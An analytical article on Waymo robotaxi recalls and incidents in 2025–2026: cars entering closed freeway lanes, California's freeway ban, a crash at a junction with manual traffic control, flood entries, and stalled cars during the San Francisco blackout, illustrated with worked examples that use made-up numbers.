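The table uses made-up numbers, with B set at 50.

| Condition of the software | p | W | p × W | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.9 | 200 | 180 | Brakes and stays in its lane |
| Ranks the closure too low | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | Enters the closed lane |
| Fails to recognise the closure | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Enters the closed lane |
| Has both faults | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Enters the closed lane |

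In the second row, perception works but the car still drives between the cones, so thousands more training images of cones would not help. In the third row, the ranking is right but p is too low. The car with both faults gives engineers the most trouble, because neither repair is enough alone. Raising W to 200 brings the expected penalty to 40, and raising p to 0.9 brings it to 36. Both are still below 50, so the car would behave exactly as before after either repair, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the fault they had repaired was not a cause.

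Setting W very high would not solve the problem. If the perception system estimates a 30% chance that an open lane is closed, perhaps because of one stray cone, a penalty of 200 makes the expected penalty 60, and the car brakes hard for no good reason. With W at 2,000, a 3% chance would have the same effect. In some emergencies, an empty closed lane is also the best place to go. The ranking therefore has to depend on how serious the other hazard is, and in a trained network it may not exist as a number that an engineer can change.

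The school bus fault of 2025 was also an error in how the car prioritized dangers. In both cases, engineers had given the car a sensible way to avoid one danger, but the car used it when avoiding another danger should have come first.

### What the June repair changed

The first version of the filing that NHTSA posted, dated 17 June, described the repair only in general terms. By the amended version of 2 July, Waymo had installed it on every car capable of driverless operation and could list the changes:

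- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- a higher priority for construction zones relative to other freeway hazards;
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone;
- a better response to emergency vehicles, again when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone;
- operational changes to identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them;
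- more scope for remote assistance if a car does enter one.

This repair is more thorough than the school bus hotfix, which mainly changed one priority. It addresses both of the causes that Waymo named and is meant to limit the harm if a car enters a construction zone anyway. But the new priority, the lower speed and the response to emergency vehicles all require the system to have some indication that it is near or inside a construction zone. If recognition fails completely, the later safeguards don't activate. The onboard checker that Koopman described has the same weakness.

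Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the company said it had improved "advanced scene recognition" and routing, and that it expected to return to freeways in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days.

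### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The repair failed, and on 19 November Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

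The last three incidents are the most awkward for Waymo. On 6 November, the company had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed for construction and marked with cones. The filing's wording suggests that Waymo was narrowing the operating domain to keep cars away from likely closures, instead of improving how they handled them. That approach is only as reliable as the information about where the closures are, and their locations change.

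| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then added measures against planned closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Suspended freeway rides in all markets |

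The spring's 13 entries occurred within 38 days and the autumn's 11 within 40. The repair probably helped more than these similar counts suggest, because the fleet had grown and the figures leave out how many closures the cars passed correctly. If the cars met twice as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate fell by more than half. The gap between the end of July and the start of October might mean that the cars entered no closures in that time, or only that Waymo's count for the recall began on 1 October.

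Entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on one day in November. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer than 24 separate situations. This is mildly encouraging given Koopman's argument about the long tail, since fewer kinds of hazard are easier to fix. But the clusters also suggest a missed opportunity, because a fleet operator can in principle route other cars away within minutes if the software or a remote worker detects the first car's error. Waymo did redirect its other cars after the 2024 incident in San Francisco.

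Unlike the spring recall, the autumn recall covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth. Wilkins reports that the incidents involved both generations. Because their hardware differs, the fault is more likely to lie in the software they share than in one generation's cameras or lidar.

Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and attributed them to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As with the school buses, the lack of crashes is weak evidence of low risk. Even if one entry in five led to a crash, eleven entries would still pass without one about 9% of the time. Koopman's objection to how companies use the term "edge case" also applies to calling these circumstances unusual. Lane closures are a routine part of freeway maintenance, and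 these were common enough that eleven cars entered them in six weeks.

### A police roadblock on Interstate 280 and California's ban

Two incidents led California to act. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break.

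In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind because the police officer probably didn't want to be passed.

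According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked the shoulder too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The main danger in such a case is that a car that gets past the roadblock will drive at speed towards people further ahead, who are standing in the road because they believe the police are holding back the traffic.

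During a traffic break, the movement of a police car is the only instruction, with no cones or signs to close a lane, and drivers have to work out what the officer is trying to achieve. A system that handles the scene piece by piece could correctly perceive a slow vehicle, flashing lights and an open strip of road to one side, and conclude that it should overtake. June's improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise open freeway might not meet that condition, in which case the repair would have had no effect.

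On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, prohibited Waymo from operating or testing its cars without a driver on any freeway in the state. It announced the restriction six days later. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department said the November incidents had followed both an earlier restriction and corrective actions after similar incidents in May. Waymo told Potter's publication, Motor1, that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents".

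The DMV has the stronger argument. It would be fair to call the events "isolated" if each had a separate cause that disappeared once Waymo fixed it. But after a repair aimed specifically at construction zones, cars again drove past cones into them. Waymo may well be right that such entries are rare per mile driven, but that doesn't make them isolated from one another.

On the day of the California order, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Rides on city streets continued, but Waymo now drives on freeways only for testing, with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counted this as the second such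 pause since the launch, and Waymo's filing also lists the restriction in April after the Phoenix events.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. When Rivers reported on the recalls on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and its cars were still off the freeways.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

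Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, on 19 November about junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It stems from a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

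A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA that month, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), very probably describes the same event, although the published copy omits the day. At 10:01 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel was heading west in Austin and reached a junction where several officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and entered the junction. At the same time, a southbound car entered at an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the two collided while it was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, though both vehicles had to be towed. Waymo recorded that the crash happened within the car's operating domain.

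The car had obeyed a human gesture, which might seem the hardest part. Another Platform Aeronaut report describes a Waymo car doing something similar in Los Angeles in January, when it approached a green light and began to slow for a uniformed officer standing partly in the road. That officer was in view, but in May the car had to keep following an instruction from someone it could no longer see.

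People do this without effort, but the way a driving system represents a scene does not guarantee it. The instruction "this lane must wait" limits what the car may do, so it does not appear in the list of objects that perception produces. It still applies after the gesture has ended and while the officer is out of sight, but it is lost once the raised hand is no longer visible unless some part of the system stores it. If an officer gave a signal eight seconds ago and a lorry has blocked the view since, the five seconds of history that Baniodeh and colleagues gave their model would contain no trace of the signal. Waymo's cars in service may keep a longer history, but the system would still need a way to determine which old events matter.

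The system also has to judge when an instruction expires. Suppose an officer holds each stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average and might release it at any moment. The probability that the order to stop still applies after t seconds without a view of the officer is then

P(t) = e^(−t/30).

After five seconds, the chance that the officer's stop signal still applies is 85%, so the car should keep waiting. After a minute it is about 14%, and the car may be blocking a lane that the officer has released. The car can look for other evidence, such as whether vehicles beside it have started to move, and it can ask a remote worker. Waiting a few seconds too long usually causes only a short delay, so the car should by default stay put until the officer comes back into view. But the wait needs a limit, because officers leave, hand over to colleagues or let the traffic lights take over again.

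This mistake is more likely when the junction is empty. A gap in the cross traffic is normally a good reason to go, but when officers are directing traffic, it often means that they have just stopped one stream and are about to release another, as happened in Austin. The recorded driving that networks learn from will contain far more gaps of the ordinary kind. A system that uses surrounding traffic as a cue, as the networks of Jeon and colleagues partly did, would be least reliable when an officer has changed what that traffic means.

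One possible fix is to store the instruction explicitly. Once the system detects that someone is directing traffic, it would mark the junction as manually controlled and its own lane as held. It would clear those marks only after a visible signal to go or an answer from a remote worker. The software could still mistake a pedestrian waving to a friend for an officer, or an officer's signal to another lane for a signal to its own. Waymo has said that its update is meant to improve the response to manual commands, but has not described how the update does this.

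The company began sending out that update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes the late recall notice partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. It will be hard to tell whether the update works, because the recall is based on one known crash, which required an officer, a badly timed obstruction and another car entering at that moment. If that combination caused only one crash in all the months before the update, a few months without another would be likely even if the update changed nothing.

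## Flooded roads

On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but still drove in, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. No one was injured, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

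The recall covers 3,791 driving systems of both hardware generations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The system at least detected the water, but it responded wrongly. In the terms of the closed-lane example, this looks like a fault in ranking.

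However, Waymo left the cause field in the report blank. The software may have calculated that deep water was unlikely, or that stopping would be worse than driving on. The restriction to higher-speed roads suggests the second explanation, because stopping is more dangerous in fast traffic.

Waymo's cars had trouble with floods before 20 April, when the company's chronology begins. About two weeks earlier, another car got caught in high water in San Antonio, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. In Phoenix, floodwater had trapped Waymo cars with passengers aboard, including during a storm the previous September.

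### What the sensors can tell about standing water

Whether a car can cross a flooded road depends mainly on the water's depth and speed. None of the car's sensors measures depth directly.

Dry asphalt scatters a lidar pulse in all directions, so some of the light returns to the car. Smooth water reflects most of the pulse away, as a mirror would. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) recorded flooded roads around Brisbane with a car carrying cameras and lidar, and found that the lidar often got no reliable return from most of the water. Missing returns are a useful clue to flooding, but a wet patch can cause them as well as a deep pool. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a layer of water on asphalt as a cause of missing ground returns.

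Lidar pulses that do return from water can show objects in the wrong place. In tests of lidar for boats, *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) found that calm river water reflected objects on the bank, making them appear to lie beneath the surface. A single scan did not contain enough information to tell these reflections from real objects. Radar is no better at measuring depth, because its radio waves barely penetrate water. Echoes from rain and the road surface can also hide real objects from radar.

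Cameras provide more information, but water varies greatly in appearance and can look like sky, mud or dark asphalt. Malone and colleagues tested several existing methods for marking water in an image. They scored each method by dividing the overlap between the marked area and the true area by the total area the two covered. A network trained on one of their five sites scored 87% there but between 7% and 31% at the other four. At one site it missed most of the flooding at a moderate distance and marked it fairly well only from close up. The distance matters because a car travelling at 40 mph that starts braking after half a second, at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, needs about 50 metres to stop. Shadows and uneven road surfaces also caused false alarms, which would make a car brake unnecessarily.

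These were research models, some built for other purposes, and Waymo's software is probably much better. It did detect the water in San Antonio.

To estimate depth from an image, software usually needs an object of known size, such as a wheel or the pole of a stop sign. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) reports that one stop-sign method had an average error of about 12 cm. This is a large error for an electric car, whose underfloor battery is sensitive to water roughly 15 to 25 cm deep. Fuad and Qian trained a vision-language model on about 190,000 synthetic images of seven types of vehicle in water up to 40 cm deep. Its average error was below 1 cm. But the first car to reach a flooded dip at night may have no other vehicle to judge the depth by.

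A car can also estimate depth from a detailed map. Still water is level, so its surface is at the same height as the road at the water's edge. If the mapped road dips 60 cm below that height, the water is 60 cm deep at the lowest point. Malone and colleagues recorded four of their five sites again when they were dry, partly to support methods that use maps. This approach would work best for water pooled under bridges. It is less reliable in a current, where the surface may slope and the flood may have washed away part of the road.

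### Stopping or going on

A car that stops in a fast lane risks a rear-end crash. A car that goes on risks losing control in deep water. Let p be the estimated probability that the water is deep, D the cost of driving into deep water, and S the expected cost of stopping. If shallow water costs nothing, the car should stop whenever

p × D > S.

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration, with D set at 100. The penalty for stopping is 1 if the road behind is empty and 20 if traffic is close behind.

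| Probability that the water is deep | Expected cost of going on | Best choice, road behind empty | Best choice, traffic close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | Go on | Go on |
| 10% | 10 | Stop | Go on |
| 40% | 40 | Stop | Stop |

Most wet patches belong in the first row, so a car can't stop for all of them. In the second row, the right choice depends on the traffic, so a fixed rule about water would sometimes be wrong.

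The estimate should also depend on the weather. Suppose one patch of water in a hundred is deep in ordinary rain, and one in five during a flash flood. If a camera image is five times as likely to come from deep water as from shallow, the probability of deep water is about 5% in ordinary rain and 56% in a flash flood. With traffic close behind, the car should go on in the first case and stop in the second, although the image is the same. There was plenty of evidence from the weather in San Antonio, where two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April and 4.42 inches of rain fell at the airport, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

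Slowing down was a sensible first step. It gives the cameras more time and a closer view, and it also lowers S, because drivers behind have already begun to brake. A planner that repeats the calculation as the car approaches should therefore favor stopping more and more. If the car keeps going anyway, the lower speed does little to protect it from water deep enough to carry it away.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

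Waymo's interim remedy took effect on the day of the incident. The company used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars from driving at more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) called this an interim software update, but the filing describes a change in when and where the cars may drive.

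The number of times that cars drive into deep water is the number of times they meet it, n, multiplied by the probability q that they drive in when they do. If a fleet meets deep water 100 times a year and q is 30%, its cars drive in 30 times. If weather rules prevent 80 of those encounters, that number falls to six, but q is still 30%, so a car that meets deep water despite the rules is no more likely to stop than before.

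The 20 remaining encounters are also the ones the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate. A burst water main, for example, can flood a street in clear weather. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst main (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

Narrowing the domain still has advantages as a first measure. Waymo could do it within hours, and it was less likely to break something else than new driving software, such as the release that caused the school bus fault. In the San Antonio incident, a rule tied to official warnings might also have kept the car off the road. But Waymo was already restricting service because of weather. In December 2025, it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe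 weather*. The April remedy tightened an existing safeguard, much as Waymo did with its freeway restrictions that spring.

### Atlanta, one month later

On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. At about 6 p.m., an empty Waymo car got stuck on North Avenue in water that rose almost to the top of its wheel wells, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta after ride gets stuck* (2026). Waymo said the car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped". It may have stopped in shallow water that then rose around it. A woman whose car got stuck beside it said the water came up very fast, and she had to climb out through her window.

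The weather rules did not keep the Waymo car off the flooded road. *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company told FOX 5 Atlanta the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own internal triggers could take effect.

Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. One of them was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her car got stuck three times:

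- It tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it took the right lane, which held more water, although cars were getting through more easily on the left. An agent had to reverse it again.

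This is one passenger's account, but it suggests faults beyond the one in the recall. The car in San Antonio slowed for the water, but if the car near the college entered at normal speed, it probably either failed to detect the water or took it to be shallow. Under the bridge, the car apparently did not use the cars on the left to judge the water's depth, though Fuad and Qian's model uses that kind of evidence. In the parking lot, the car was trying to make a safe stop but picked an unsafe place. The lot was not a higher-speed road, so even a perfect repair of the defect described in the recall might not have helped there.

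By 21 May, Waymo had halted rides in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since April (Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Four days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) included a statement that rides had resumed in every city where Waymo had paused them, but it also listed San Antonio as still paused.

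Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, grouped the flood remedy with the first measures against school bus violations and freeway closures. In all three cases, he wrote, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He concluded that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard in real time. What happened in Atlanta supports that conclusion. The restrictions may still have prevented many other entries into floodwater, but Waymo has not published how often its cars encountered it before and after 20 April.

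### No final remedy by December

NHTSA told Waymo on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company had not supplied a remedy and must describe one in an amended report. No amended report was public by early December. For the first freeway recall, Waymo had described its software repair within about a month of deciding on the recall.

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had been monitoring the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor still counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets.

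Some of these cars may have been too cautious. One blocked the shallower lane at a junction. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes video of another in a flooded crosswalk while other vehicles drove around it. If Waymo had made its cars more likely to stop for water, this error would be expected, because a car that can't judge depth will also stop for water it could cross. But these cars could equally have broken down after driving into water that was too deep, and the videos don't show which happened.

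The service resumed the next day. On 23 November, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo took its cars off the Bay Area's streets at 4 a.m., before the flooding began. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company did not say when they would return.

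## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the limits of remote help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark on many main roads. The blackout affected hundreds of Waymo cars within hours, whereas floods and closed freeway lanes had usually affected a few at a time.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They drove through more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But some cars sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that they could go, then waited at the junction for the answer. When many cars sent requests at once, the answers took longer and the waiting cars blocked the road.

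Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but for hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

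The company did not explain the jump at 5 p.m. The sun had just set, and more cars may have had trouble at dark, crowded junctions. This fits one passenger's account, reported by Mijares Torres (2025) in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Michele Riva's car kept moving on quieter streets, then stopped a minute from his destination at a busy junction where many people were crossing. Riva couldn't get through to customer support, so he got out and walked.

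Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautioned that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

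At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The total may be much higher, but Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It had also withheld the number of stops at first, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

### Ambulances and fire engines behind stalled cars

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. The previous Saturday had six. In one case, a stalled Waymo car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. In three others, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

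- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

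The substation incident happened almost three hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain it.

During the Grant Avenue fire, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he sent five such messages in three hours. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, with one call lasting 53 minutes, and spent most of the time on hold. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 p.m., but the city recorded the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

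SFMTA acknowledged that it couldn't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also thought its records missed many incidents, because emergency staff had more urgent work than documenting them. The blackout may have been novel for the driving system, as Waymo told the commission, but the company had already had a warning about its hotline. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

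A blocked road does not always cause a long delay. On 1 March 2026, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in downtown Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The ambulance driver looked for another route. According to The Texas Tribune, a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Officials said the incident did not significantly affect patient care.

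San Francisco had dozens of stalled cars, whereas Austin had one, with an officer close by who was trained to move it. San Francisco's fire department was also receiving 58% more calls than on an average day. When a car is in the way, the city's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and drive the car away themselves if the company can't move it. Each time, this takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

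### What remote workers see and do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Aurora said that if nobody answers a request, the lorry must still be able to stop safely, for example by pulling off the freeway.

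In its reply to Markey, Waymo described a shared pool of workers, none of whom watches a particular car. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, which software assigns to a worker certified for that type of question. Simple requests include checking whether the car is clean or whether someone is still inside. For a harder request, the worker might draw a path around an obstacle. The driving system then decides whether to use the answer, and the worker returns to the pool. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Most requests go unanswered because the car resolves the question first. A more experienced team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing.

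A remote worker at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car does, and can also see its planned actions. Zoox and Waymo say their remote workers never drive the cars. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A worker can take over once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, then drive it at up to 10 mph to get it out of a bad position.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way signal delay |
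|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training | Median 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
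| May Mobility, a shuttle operator | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for employing staff overseas, where the signal delay is longer and workers need only a local driving licence. Research cited in the report found that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 30 mph travels about four metres, could make remote driving dangerous. But an extra tenth of a second from Manila or anywhere else matters little when a car is stopped at a dark traffic light, if its request has been waiting for five minutes.

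The number of workers matters more in a blackout. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The staffing needed also depends on how often cars ask for help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen over time.

### Koopman's four conditions

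Waymo presents remote assistance as useful extra information for a car that remains in charge. Koopman disagrees, arguing that robotaxis can't currently operate safely in general use without it. The blackout supports his view, because Waymo said in its filing that a car unsure about a dark traffic light waits until a worker deals with its request. A car in that situation still controlled its steering and brakes, but it couldn't finish its trip without a person.

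Koopman sets four conditions for remote assistance to work, the first being that the car must recognise when it needs help. He considers this a huge technical challenge because machine-learning systems are over-confident. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise the signs for a closed ramp, so nothing triggered a request for help. In San Francisco, cars requested help at many junctions that Waymo later judged they could have crossed unaided. Engineers can make a car request help more readily, which catches more of its errors but also gives the remote staff more work.

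The worker also has to understand the scene, and a live picture may not be enough. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car, and a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back. At a four-way stop, the worker would have to know who arrived first. Replaying the last few seconds can provide this information but takes time.

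The worker also needs enough time and control to resolve the situation after understanding it. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. This condition clearly wasn't met in the blackout, because answers arrived late. Even a prompt answer might not have freed a car already boxed in by traffic, and Waymo's tool for creeping forward is meant only for getting cars off fast roads.

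Finally, remote help depends on workers rarely making mistakes. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubted this, citing the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a remote worker's wrong answer. The assurance is plausible for some kinds of advice, since a car can refuse to follow a suggested path if it detects a cyclist on it. But if a car asks whether a light is red because it can't tell, it has nothing to check the answer against. Koopman thinks it is unreasonable to expect the car to catch such an error in time.

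Waymo tries to prevent mistakes by testing its workers, retraining them every six months and withdrawing a worker's certificate immediately after an error. It also measures how quickly they answer. In a surge, speed and accuracy conflict, because each extra second a worker spends on one junction makes the other cars wait longer.

### How a queue forms

An illustrative example with made-up numbers shows how suddenly the waiting can start. Suppose a fleet's cars meet 200 dark traffic lights a minute and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, or half a minute. The number of workers needed is then

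workers = lights per minute × share of cars that ask × minutes per request.

If 10% of the cars ask for help, answering them takes 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 workers. The table shows what happens with 20 workers on duty, who can answer 40 requests a minute.

| Share of cars that ask | Requests a minute | Workers needed | Queue with 20 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | Stays short |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | Stays short |
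| 20% | 40 | 20 | No spare capacity |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | Grows by 20 requests a minute |

At 30%, 300 requests are waiting after 15 minutes, and a car joining the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes. The staff are working as fast as before, and each car is behaving as its engineers intended. In practice, the company would need some spare workers even at 10%, because requests arrive in bursts.

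A real queue can't hold more cars than the fleet has on the road. Waiting cars also don't reach new traffic lights, so fewer requests arrive. But they block junctions and hold up everyone else. Each request may also take longer as the streets fill up and the scenes become harder to understand. If the time per request doubles to a minute, the company needs twice as many workers.

Even if Waymo's cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 6 p.m., they averaged only about 19 a minute. If every car had asked for help at each crossing and each request had taken 30 seconds, about ten workers could have kept up on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later, though they served all its cities. Having too few workers for the average load therefore doesn't explain the backlog. Most of the requests may have come after 5 p.m., or they may have taken far longer than 30 seconds or required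 a certificate that few workers held. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine the cause.

### Many cars with the same problem

Planning remote staffing from normal days works well if cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 50 minutes on average, one because of a double-parked van, another because of a fallen branch. That makes 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, only about one minute in a thousand will have more than 35. A company that can handle 35 requests a minute, less than twice the average, will therefore have enough staff almost all the time.

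In a blackout, the requests have a common cause. If the outage makes every car request help ten times as often, 200 requests arrive each minute, and staffing based on normal variation is far too low. Six hours of tenfold demand once a year would raise the company's annual average by only about 0.6%. The fall in requests per mile that Waymo reported to Markey is real progress, but it is a poor guide to how many cars will request help at once.

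Backups can also fail together. Suppose 1% of stopped cars block an ambulance, and the hotline is too busy to answer 1% of calls. If these failures were independent, both would happen for one stopped car in 10,000. But on 20 December the same power cut stopped the cars, flooded the hotline with calls and put some of Waymo's facilities out of action. Waymo's riders couldn't reach support either, as Riva found.

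Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This sensible precaution reduces new requests for help, but the company has to act early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, when hundreds of cars may already have been in traffic.

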